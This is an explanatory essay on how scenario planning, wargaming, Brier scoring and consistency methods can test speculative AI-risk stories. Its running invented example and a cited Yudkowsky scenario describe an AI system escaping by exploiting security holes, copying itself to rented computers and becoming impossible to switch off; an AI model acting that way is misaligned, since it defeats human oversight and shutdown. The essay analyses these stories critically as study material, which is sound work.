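# Disciplining Speculative AI Scenarios with Wargaming and Scenario Planning

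## What scenarios and wargames are, and why AI arguments use them

Scenario planning and wargaming are methods for preparing decisions about the future. Scenario planners describe ways events might unfold and ask what an organisation would do in each case. Wargamers assign people the roles of the parties to a conflict, let them make decisions, and use rules to work out the consequences. Both methods developed in military planning, and companies, climate researchers and civil servants later adopted them. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence now use them too.

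### Why arguments about advanced AI rely on stories

Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so an analyst studying a new drug mostly needs to find out how often it happens, and can do that by counting patients. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show what analysts of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) lack. Many of the possible harms have never happened, and some have never occurred to anyone, so analysts have no complete list of events to assign probabilities to. In the simplest insurance model, the total loss over a period is X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. Without past cases, analysts can't estimate N by counting, and they can't estimate Z without some description of what went wrong.

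Forecasters have the same trouble. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They conclude that historical analogies help little, because nothing like AGI has happened before. The field also lacks forecasts that can already be checked against outcomes, which would show whose probabilities deserve trust.

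Insurers face a similar gap with terrorism, and the US government fills it with an invented scenario. Its terrorism insurance programme has sent insurers a description of a fictional car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta and asked them to estimate their losses. The description specifies 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour. This detail lets an insurer look up which policies it has sold in the affected streets, and the exercise does not depend on anyone expecting that particular bomb.

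Arguments about AI risk use stories in much the same way, though usually with less documentation. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public figures' statements about AI risk into separate claims, contrasts the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable. Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI system escapes by exploiting security holes, because asking humans to copy it would be slow and might alert them. Being specific is an improvement because critics can dispute each step, but it doesn't mean the story has been tested.

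In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, compete to build the best AI system. In January Alder's system takes over most of the company's research, and Alder's progress triples. Birch learns of this in March and, to keep up, cuts its safety testing from three months to two weeks. In June Birch releases a system with a flaw that the longer tests would have caught. The system copies itself to rented computers around the world, and by September nobody can switch it off.

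Each sentence is fairly easy to believe, but each depends on assumptions. Automated research may not triple the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues note that growing automation could be needed just to maintain the present pace. Birch might respond to the news by hiring away Alder's staff or by asking for regulation. The longer tests might have missed the flaw too. Somebody has to pay for the rented computers, and their owners must not notice what is happening. The government never appears in the story, which is also an assumption, and probably the easiest to miss because no sentence states it.

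Suppose a reader gives each of the five steps (faster research, shorter tests, a missed flaw, copying, no way to switch the system off) an 80% chance, provided that the earlier steps have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. One vivid story is therefore poor evidence of how likely its outcome is. The worry behind it may still be sound, since other routes may lead to the same outcome and their probabilities add up.

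### The main terms

A *scenario* is a described sequence of future events, offered as possible but not necessarily likely. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guide to using scenarios in climate research, a scenario covers many aspects of the future but leaves out most of the detail, and it must be likely enough to justify the time people spend studying it. Scenarios usually come in sets, most often of three or four, so that the differences among them represent the uncertainty. The story of Alder and Birch is a scenario, but it isn't part of a set.

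A *forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date, such as "There is a 20% chance that Birch will cut its safety testing to under one month by 30 June." Later events can show a scenario to be right or wrong only to the extent that its author has turned it into forecasts.

A *wargame* is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles and then face the consequences under a set of rules. NATO's definition mentions only a simulation of a military operation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) deliberately departs from that definition because it omits the players' decisions, which drive the game. A computer model of a battle with no human players is therefore not a wargame. Wargames can also cover subjects other than war. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer from the Hoover Institution, mentions games about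 natural disasters and economic cooperation.

A *tabletop exercise* is a wargame played mainly by discussion, usually within a day. In Intelligence Rising, for example, participants play governments and technology companies racing to build radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games totalling almost 200 hours of play, or an average of between four and five hours a game.

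*Adjudication* is the procedure for deciding what follows from the players' moves, and the *adjudicator* is the person, group or model that carries it out. If the player in charge of Birch orders an early release, the adjudicator has to decide whether the system escapes. The adjudicator might use written rules and dice, or expert judgement.

A *red team* is a group whose job is to attack a plan or argument, or to play the opponent in earnest. Red teams often take part in wargames, but they can also critique a written document without a game.

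An *indicator* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that would count for or against a scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should make planners reconsider any scenario in which AGI arrives late. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. The other is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. An outside tester could check the software indicator by giving an AI system such a project and seeing whether it finishes. The research indicator is much weaker as it stands, because "substantially" needs a definition and AI companies hold the most informative data.

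### Prussian officers and Herman Kahn

Modern wargaming began in Prussia. In 1824 a junior officer named Georg von Reisswitz demonstrated a game to General von Müffling, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, who recommended it to the whole army as training for war. Reisswitz's father had started developing the game. Players wrote orders and handed them to an umpire, who moved small blocks across a map the way he thought real troops would carry out those orders. The umpire showed each side only what its troops could see, and rolled dice to settle losses. Each turn represented two minutes of battle. Other armies soon copied the technique, and over the next two centuries most used some form of it for training and planning.

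Scenario planning came out of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces it to Herman Kahn, who in the 1950s laid out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn wanted to convince the Air Force that some sequences of events could end much better than others. He insisted that the paths were hypothetical and put no probabilities on them. Scenario planning and wargaming met at RAND, where researchers also ran crisis exercises that resembled war games. In these exercises, a scenario was the opening sketch that participants had to respond to. The researchers took the word from film and theatre, where it meant an outline of a plot.

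Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, then came to Kahn for advice, and both changed what "scenario" meant. Kahn's scenarios were sequences of steps, while Wilson and Wack described alternative end states and cared less about how the world got there. Wilson's team assigned probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market in 1980, but Wack's team refused to do so for its two futures for international oil. Shell's handling of the 1973 oil crisis later made Wack's version famous, and Wilson himself stopped using probabilities. Many AI stories, such as *AI 2027* from April 2025, return to Kahn's older form, a sequence with dates. This form is better for testing assumptions because a critic can attack a causal step but cannot do much with a bare end state.

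Scenario planners still disagree about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Wack's followers argue that a probability makes a scenario look like a forecast and draws managers towards the "most likely" one. Millett replies that managers pick favourites anyway, usually the futures they would like, and that having to state a probability makes people explain their reasoning. Millett's view is based on more than 100 scenario projects, but most used a probability-based method that Millett helped to develop, so the evidence is a practitioner's testimony rather than a controlled comparison.

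AI risk research has inherited the split. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers often build scenarios and estimate risk separately. Carpenter and colleagues propose combining the two. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. The two groups would stay independent so that the writers' enthusiasm does not bias the estimates.

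### Better forecasts and better decisions

A fire drill is useful if it reveals an exit that does not open, even if no fire follows. This usefulness is *decision value*, which is how much a method improves choices, whether or not its scenarios come true. It differs from *predictive value*, which is how much a method improves the accuracy of forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy made a similar distinction for weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He separated a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the weather that follows, from its value, meaning how much people benefit from using it.

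A forecast can also be accurate but of little use. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still does not know whether any available policy would change that chance.

The two kinds of value are separate but not independent. If 300 people spend 15 minutes on the fire drill, it takes 75 working hours. The drill is worth holding if p × B > C, where p is the chance of a fire, B is the harm that the drill would avert in a fire, and C is the value of that working time. The drill clearly passes this test, even without a precise p. But if p were one in a billion, the drill would be a waste of time, however instructive people found it. So the common claim that scenarios have nothing to do with likelihood goes too far, because planners need at least a rough probability, though often not an exact one.

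This matters for AI because planners cannot prepare for everything. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that governments must plan for the full range of scenarios rather than the single most likely forecast. That seems right when the uncertainty is this deep. But limited budgets force planners to leave some scenarios out, and to choose which ones, they have to consider how likely each is.

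Wargamers mostly claim only that their games have decision value. The Ministry of Defence tells its staff that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable, and warns against drawing lessons from a single run. PolicyEd likewise treats games as a way to learn why people chose as they did, not to predict what will happen. These are professional rules of thumb, and experiments could in principle overturn them. A game can also change decisions without having decision value, because a vivid game can move a minister towards a worse choice as easily as towards a better one. PolicyEd reports that organisations have altered the rules of games to get the outcome they wanted and have leaked convenient results.

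### How to score a forecast

Predictive value is the easier of the two to measure, and the usual yardstick comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name:

P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability given to outcome j in forecast i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 2, for one who is always certain and wrong.

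Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that Birch will shorten its tests, and so a 10% chance that it will not. If Birch does shorten them, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.50 either way. (Many later writers count only one of the two terms, which halves every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 1.)

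Because confident mistakes are penalized heavily, forecasters score best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect an average score of 0.42. Saying 90% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.50, the same as saying 50%.

A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten forecasts of rain, it rained three times, and the score was 0.19. Someone who had said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecaster had skill at telling wet days from dry ones. Rainfall records supply that baseline, but no such records exist for the escape of an AI system, so a scorer has to find another standard, such as a rival group's forecasts. Brier also acknowledged an old complaint about scoring, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful.

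### Three checks on a story

The story of Alder and Birch contains no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. It can still be disciplined through rules for what may happen, organised opposition, and comparison with later events.

Rules set before the story starts limit what its author can make happen. A rule might require Birch to own enough computing power for any model it trains, or require every story to be paired with an alternative in which the government acts in April. In a wargame, adjudication imposes such limits at each move.

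Opposition brings in people who want the story to go differently. Someone playing the government will not do nothing from January to September just because the plot depends on it, and a red team will ask who pays for the rented computers.

To compare a scenario with events, its author must write down dated indicators and probabilities, then wait. If the scenario ends in catastrophe, confirming the ending would come too late to help anyone, so the useful checks are on the early steps, such as whether Alder's research speeds up and whether Birch cuts its tests. Those steps can come true even if the ending does not, so accurate forecasts of them support the ending only as far as the causal links from those steps to the ending hold.

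## How scenario methods expose and limit assumptions

Planners most often build scenarios by choosing two uncertainties and crossing them, which gives four worlds. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits Shell's Pierre Wack with creating this technique in the 1970s and reports that consultants had since made it their default. Two stricter methods, morphological analysis and cross-impact balance analysis, handle more factors and remove inconsistent combinations. These methods all make planners write down assumptions that a single story can leave unstated, but the planners' choices add new ones.

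### Four worlds from two uncertainties

In its *Futures Toolkit*, the UK Government Office for Science (2024) advises civil servants to have at least six people spend about two hours listing drivers, which are trends likely to shape the policy area. The group works through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings so that it doesn't miss a whole category. It then places each driver on a chart by importance and uncertainty. Drivers that are high on both become "critical uncertainties", and there should be at least ten of these.

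A second workshop turns these uncertainties into axes. In *Scenarios* (2024), the facilitators' script, participants describe each uncertainty as a line between two opposite outcomes. They sort the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for the most important line in each. The two winning lines cross to form four quadrants, each representing a possible world. Groups spend 15 minutes on each world, describing its schools, shops, politics and so on, and someone later writes up all four as narratives. Officials can then test a policy against each one.

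The vote is probably the most arbitrary step. Ten uncertainties in two categories of five allow 25 pairs of axes, and the participants keep one. For Alder and Birch, the two AI companies in the invented story, they might choose the speed of automated research and the intensity of competition. The government can then stay in the background of all four worlds, as it did in the original story. If they make regulation an axis instead, two of the worlds must have an active government. The recipe has no test of which pair is better, and the *Futures Toolkit* concedes that choosing scenarios is "as much art as science".

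The ends of an axis can also hide assumptions. In the workshop script's pandemic example, one end combines a short pandemic, fast vaccine development and no recurrence, while the other combines a long pandemic, slow vaccine development and recurrence. In the COVID-19 pandemic, companies developed vaccines within a year, but the disease kept coming back. The axis has no place for that combination, so planners using it would have left out what happened.

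A workshop's results also depend on who attends and how long they stay. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene* that participants consider only the factors they have time for, and that organisations can't easily repeat the workshop whenever conditions change.

### Removing combinations that do not fit

Morphological analysis lets planners build scenarios from more than two factors. They list the possible states of each factor, judge which pairs of states are incompatible, and delete every combination that contains such a pair. Judging pairs takes less work than judging whole combinations because there are fewer of them. Nine yes-or-no factors have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of states, and 20 factors have over a million combinations but only 760 pairs.

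Three factors from the story of Alder and Birch can each take two states. Alder's research pace triples or stays the same. Birch tests its systems for two weeks or three months. The government enforces a three-month minimum for tests or sets no minimum. Together, these give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Two-week tests contradict an enforced three-month minimum, so the planners delete the two combinations that contain both. If they also judge that Birch would not cut its tests unless Alder sped up, they delete one more, leaving five. The first two deletions follow from what the words mean, but the third rests on a claim about Birch's motives that could be wrong. Birch might cut its tests because it is running out of money. A cross in a grid doesn't show which kind of reason led to a deletion, so planners should record the reason for each one.

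Some planners score pairs instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of how human technology might develop and what traces of it could be visible from far away, used a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). A language model supplied arguments, and people decided the scores and kept pairs that scored 2 or 3. Pairs with "low" consistency are still possible, so this cut-off can remove futures that might happen.

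### Scoring how factors affect one another

Cross-impact balance analysis adds the direction and strength of each influence. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes the procedure. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually from −3 to +3. For a given scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that bear on each state of each factor. The scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total:

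Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every state l

Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the effect of state k of factor i on state l of factor j. Ties count as consistent.

In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions of a statement, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Of the 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations of opinions, only two are consistent with these influences. Either everybody is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree with the statement while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both cases, although neither influences the other directly. Few people would spot this by looking at the influences one at a time.

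For Alder and Birch, suppose the experts give these scores:

- A tripled pace at Alder promotes two-week tests at Birch (+2), and an unchanged pace restricts them (−2).
- An enforced minimum strongly restricts two-week tests (−3), and the absence of one has no effect (0).
- A tripled pace alarms ministers and promotes a minimum (+2), while an unchanged pace restricts one (−2).

The opposite state always gets the opposite score, and nothing in this small model affects Alder's pace.

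| Alder's pace | Birch's tests | Government | Morphological analysis | Cross-impact balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triples | Two weeks | Minimum | Contradiction | Fails |
| Triples | Two weeks | No minimum | Survives | Fails |
| Triples | Three months | Minimum | Survives | Survives |
| Triples | Three months | No minimum | Survives | Fails |
| Unchanged | Two weeks | Minimum | Contradiction | Fails |
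| Unchanged | Two weeks | No minimum | Judged implausible | Fails |
| Unchanged | Three months | Minimum | Survives | Fails |
| Unchanged | Three months | No minimum | Survives | Survives |

The second row is the original story. It passes morphological analysis but fails the stricter test, because a tripled pace gives "minimum" a total of +2 and "no minimum" a total of −2. If the experts decide that ministers would rather protect a national champion, and change the effect of a tripled pace on a minimum from +2 to −1, the original story becomes consistent and the third row, in which the government steps in, fails. The result therefore depends on a single score about a government that the story never mentioned. This tells an analyst what to investigate next, though the method can't show which score is right.

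Abdelwahed and colleagues note that morphological and cross-impact methods produce an end state and leave out the path to it. This limitation matters for AI stories because most of them are sequences of events. In their simplified example of an oil crisis, a united cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Each event is possible when it happens, but the end state is implausible because a divided cartel is still enforcing the embargo. Their program, Polyscene, applies consistency rules to every state along the way.

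### Nine factors and ten AI futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis to write AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a definition. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that AI agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster.

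The nine questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG's staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines and drafted each one year by year. They published four exclusion rules, which together leave 210 combinations. Most of the reduction to about ten therefore came from the staff's judgement about which futures resembled each other and which mattered most.

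The exclusions contain contestable claims. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because AI would probably not become a security priority without the rapid gains from such research. But governments can also spend money because they expect gains. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) exist without large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose what to prepare for, but counting the scenarios would exaggerate how often open models lead to misuse.

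The published code for that last exclusion mistakenly pairs open-weight models with inadequate guardrails, so taken literally it deletes the misuse cases that CFG meant to keep. CFG also defines a "narrow" American lead over China inconsistently, as less than one year in its list of factors and as at least one year in an exclusion. These mistakes may have done little harm, because the staff seem to have worked from the meaning of each combination rather than from the code. Critics can find them only because CFG published its definitions and rules, which is an advantage over an undocumented story.

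CFG then asked experts from academia, civil society and government, 20 by its count, to comment, and deliberately left out people who worked in the AI industry. The experts received a draft in September 2024 and joined feedback sessions that November. CFG's staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings. Not all the reviewers were independent of the material, however. Two belonged to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and CFG had drawn on that scenario for its estimates of computing power. It had also taken early ideas about factors from a 2021 story by one of the two, Daniel Kokotajlo.

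CFG's published set, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG presents them on two axes (fast or gradual progress, and centralised or decentralised development), which is close to the format the nine factors were supposed to improve on. The writers also brought back factors they had earlier set aside. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls because developers run out of good training data and the economy weakens, neither of which was among the nine factors. CFG does list the main assumptions at the start of each scenario, so readers can see them.

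### What plausibility and consistency leave open

CFG decided not to give its scenarios probabilities, yet one of its main takeaways is that futures without disruption are "unlikely". The scenarios can't support this claim because CFG's staff chose which futures to include. Even if all ten endings involved disruption, they wouldn't show how likely a future without it is.

The word "plausible" can blur the difference between possible and likely. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* includes plausibility in its definition of a scenario, and most planners list it among their criteria. Abdelwahed and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one that can happen, whether or not it is likely, and treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. By that definition, almost any scenario is plausible unless it breaks a law of nature or contradicts itself. Planners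 who discard futures as "implausible" must be using a stricter standard, which in practice is a rough, unwritten probability threshold. It would be better to state the threshold, for example as "we left out anything we considered less than 1% likely".

An unstated threshold also gives powerful people an easy way to reject scenarios they dislike. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) describe how a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center presented futures in 2006 that included commercial space companies. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, so they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, built around the centre's traditional missions. In 2020 a commercial spacecraft carried NASA astronauts into orbit. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to guard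 against this preference for comfortable futures that seem probable.

Consistency is easier to check than plausibility, but a scenario, like a good novel, can be consistent without being true. Weimer-Jehle's two consistent combinations of opinions cannot both describe the group at the same time, so at least one is false at any moment. Planners are also limited to combining the factors they thought of.

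A test of Polyscene shows how far a systematic search can help. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and had it generate every outcome that up to five events could produce. In the resulting scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, and these covered all three wars that broke out among the six countries by January 2026. A similar exercise on shipping included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote their rules after the events, and hindsight may have helped them choose what to include.

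### The arithmetic of long stories

The 33% estimate for the story of Alder and Birch came from multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The general rule is:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the probability of the full sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a reader who finds every step convincing should still expect the sequence not to happen. Psychologists have tested experimentally whether added detail makes a story seem more likely.

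Alternative routes to an outcome can make it more likely. If three independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But if all three depend on the same security flaw and can only happen together, the chance is still 10%.

Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that splitting a claim into many steps can make it look far too unlikely, and called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Two remaining stages at 50% each would imply a 25% chance of winning, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

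Part of the trouble is that people forget to update on the earlier steps. Suppose the five steps in the story of Alder and Birch each look 50% likely today. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 3%. But suppose every step depends on whether AI systems turn out to be much more capable than expected, which is 50% likely. Each step has a 90% chance if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each step still looks 50% likely today, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%. Once the first few steps have happened, the later ones are much more likely than they looked at the start.

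People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a true probability of 98%, the whole scenario is 82% likely, but someone who cautiously estimates 90% for each step gets 35%. Some of the listed steps may not be necessary either. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the dispute, notes that Silver had counted a contested convention as the last stage, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one.

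Critics object to the word "fallacy". Yudkowsky had also attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. In the same discussion, a participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters split questions into steps all the time. Both this recollection and the Trump example are anecdotes, and a single surprise can't show that 2% was a bad forecast. The market price after four stages is better evidence, since it suggests that 50% was too low for the remaining stages.

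The multiplication rule is correct, so the dispute is about the numbers people put into it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the answer should be about 10%.

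One way to catch both errors is to also estimate the outcome directly and look for the source of any gap between the two estimates. If someone accepts the 33% for the Alder and Birch story but thinks the overall chance of an AI system escaping is 60%, other routes must account for the remaining 27 percentage points, or at least one estimate is wrong.

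## Who decides what happens in a wargame

A story's writer decides alone what happens next. In a wargame, the players choose their own moves, but someone still has to decide whether those moves work, and that decision can reintroduce untested assumptions.

Suppose a game includes Alder, one of the two AI companies in the invented story, and a rival state whose player orders spies to steal the weights of Alder's best model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often such thefts would succeed, so the outcome depends heavily on the method of adjudication.

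### One theft under four methods

Under rigid adjudication, written rules determine the outcome. Before the game, the designers rated the state's hackers "strong" and Alder's security "moderate". Their table gives this pairing a 40% chance, so the theft succeeds if a 20-sided die shows 13 or more. The die shows 11, so the theft fails. Nobody in the room has any discretion, because the designers made all the judgments when they wrote the ratings and the table. Anyone can check the recorded ratings, table and roll.

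The designers' mistakes are the main danger. If the table's 40% figure for theft is wrong, it is wrong in every game that uses the table. The table may also have no row for what a player wants to do, such as bribing one of Alder's engineers. Dice rolls can also dominate a game. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a board game at the US Naval War College in which a small fleet badly beat a larger one after a run of lucky rolls. Five such rolls in a row, each with a one-in-five chance, come up about three times in ten thousand. A fluke like this would hardly matter over a thousand games, but organisers run most wargames only once.

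Semi-rigid adjudication lets a person overrule the table's result, which would have dealt with the fluke. But the Ministry of Defence warns that pulling results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

Free adjudication leaves the decision entirely to an umpire's professional judgement. Here the umpire, a former head of security at an AI company, rules that Alder notices the upload and cuts it off halfway, so the state gets an incomplete copy and Alder gets proof of the attempt. No simple table would have produced that ruling, and the umpire could have handled a bribe just as easily. But the record may contain only the ruling, and errors are likely to come from the umpire personally, who may overrate defences like the ones they used to run or treat two similar thefts differently on different days.

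In a matrix game, the state's player has to argue that the theft would work, and the other players can argue against it. A facilitator turns the arguments into a result. One method comes from the exercise that *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) uses to compare ways of adjudicating. Each reason for success adds one to the die roll and each reason against subtracts one, up to a limit of three either way. The state's player gives three reasons: Alder has hired too fast to vet everyone, the state has planted agents in technology companies before, and copies of the weights sit in several data centres. Alder's player replies that unusual uploads set off an alarm. The balance is +2, so the roll of 11 becomes 13 and the theft succeeds.

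The players share the discretion here with the facilitator, who decides which arguments count. The record includes the players' arguments, so it is much richer than an umpire's bare ruling, and a security engineer can review them afterwards. However, players who argue fluently will probably win more often than they should, and simply counting the arguments gives a weak one the same weight as a strong one.

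The fourth method is a panel. Five experts each write down a probability without discussing it, then reveal their answers together: 10%, 20%, 25%, 35% and 70%. The median is 25%, so the theft needs a roll of 16 or more, and 11 fails again. According to Epstein, the matrix-game specialist Tom Mouat recommends using the median for groups of under about twenty, because it limits the effect of extreme answers, and recording the spread as a finding in itself. This method leaves discretion to the experts and to whoever picked them. The experts may all share a blind spot, and the median can hide the estimate of the one person who knows something the others don't. If the expert who said 70% has heard of a contractor with access to the weights, the organisers should find that out before they roll the die.

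Designers can switch between methods. Intelligence Rising, the exercise about an AI race, began as a free-form game in 2018 and got more rigid rules a year later.

### What kind of knowledge a game yields

The same order has produced three different results, although Alder's security has not changed. Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, tried to work out what anyone can still learn from such a game.

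Rubel starts from John Hanley's scale of how much is unknown in a problem. At one end, engineers know all the elements and can calculate the answer. Further along are problems of chance with known odds, and then problems in which an opponent is free to choose. At the far end are problems that people understand too little to put in any of these forms, and much of war belongs there. In the theft of Alder's weights, whether a stolen password still works is a matter of chance, and whether Alder has moved the weights offline is an opponent's choice. Perhaps nobody yet understands whether a state could do much with the weights without Alder's staff.

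Rubel thinks wargames suit such problems, but the knowledge they yield is just as loose. Rubel calls it "indicative", meaning that at best a game points to possible situations and possible causal links. Decision makers must add their own judgement to use it.

Some of what players learn holds even if the game's assumptions are wrong. In one homeland security game, the staff of a state emergency agency discovered that they had to formally request federal help rather than expect it to arrive. Alder's player might similarly find that the company has no agreed contact in government to call after a theft. Alder can check that the next morning, even if the game was unrealistic about hacking.

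Conclusions about who would win are far less reliable. Rubel gives the outcome of a rigid game some weight if its rules represent reality well. Analysts can then treat the game as "artificial military history" and trace the result back to its causes. The outcomes of free games deserve less trust because umpires sometimes start with the situation the game has to reach and look for something plausible that leads there. If the sponsor wants to study how governments respond to a theft, the theft has to succeed. The game may then reveal gaps in the governments' plans, but the success of the theft is not evidence about Alder's security.

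For the same reason, counting results across games can mislead. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. One game tested the ships' defences, but in the other the umpires sank ships on purpose to see how commanders would handle the reports. The combined losses would therefore be little evidence about the ship. Expert comments can mislead in a similar way, because organisers tend to invite the same senior people to one game after another, and one person's opinion can start to look like a repeated finding.

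### How adjudicators steer a game, and what limits them

Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a professional working group on the validity of wargames, objects to the idea that adjudicators are impartial controllers. As Epstein summarises the argument, adjudicators are the dominant players because they control the reality everybody else sees. Analysts should therefore study their behaviour just as they study the other players'.

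Organisers can steer a wargame without acting in bad faith. The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 tested whether networked communications would help commanders act faster. A small group of experts within the control team played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick and aggressive decisions, which allowed the commanders below them to strike first and win overwhelmingly. The post-game verdict was that networked speed was highly beneficial. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the verdict was invalid because the political decisions had been so unrealistic. Japan's games before Midway and the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 are better-known cases of disputed umpiring.

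Fixing the rules before play prevents an adjudicator from inventing a rule after seeing an inconvenient move. A designer who expects thefts to succeed can still set their chance of success at 80% in the table, but a sceptic can see that number and run the game again with 20%.

Written reasons also make judgement calls easier to check. Umpires who lose track of their assumptions can break the game's rules, a fault wargamers call the "hand wave". Epstein reports a remedy from CNA, an American research organisation, which is to record the main assumptions behind each ruling. If an umpire writes only "the theft fails", a critic has nothing to dispute, but adding "because Alder would notice a slow upload" gives a security engineer a claim to test.

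Separating the adjudicators from the designers removes one obvious motive for steering the game. Rubel would go further and have a disinterested body sponsor the game, or at least analyse it, because sponsors dislike unwelcome results and contractors hope for the next contract. Even a military college needs to protect its staff from being fired when its games embarrass someone. Outsiders can't always check for such interests. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it is not always clear who paid for a game.

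Repeated play helps most when the assumptions change between runs. At the end of the Cold War, FMC Corporation, which made armoured vehicles, held a game about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The players could not strike a deal and concluded that a different company would be a better partner. FMC's head, who had been discussing the merger for over two years, kept telling them to think again. According to the Ministry of Defence, the team replayed the game several times with different starting assumptions and got the same answer, which the head eventually accepted. The answer evidently did not depend on any assumption the team varied, though it may have depended on one they kept.

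### When an outcome counts as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much an outcome should change someone's mind. Let H be the hypothesis that a determined state could steal Alder's weights, and let E be a successful theft in the game. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

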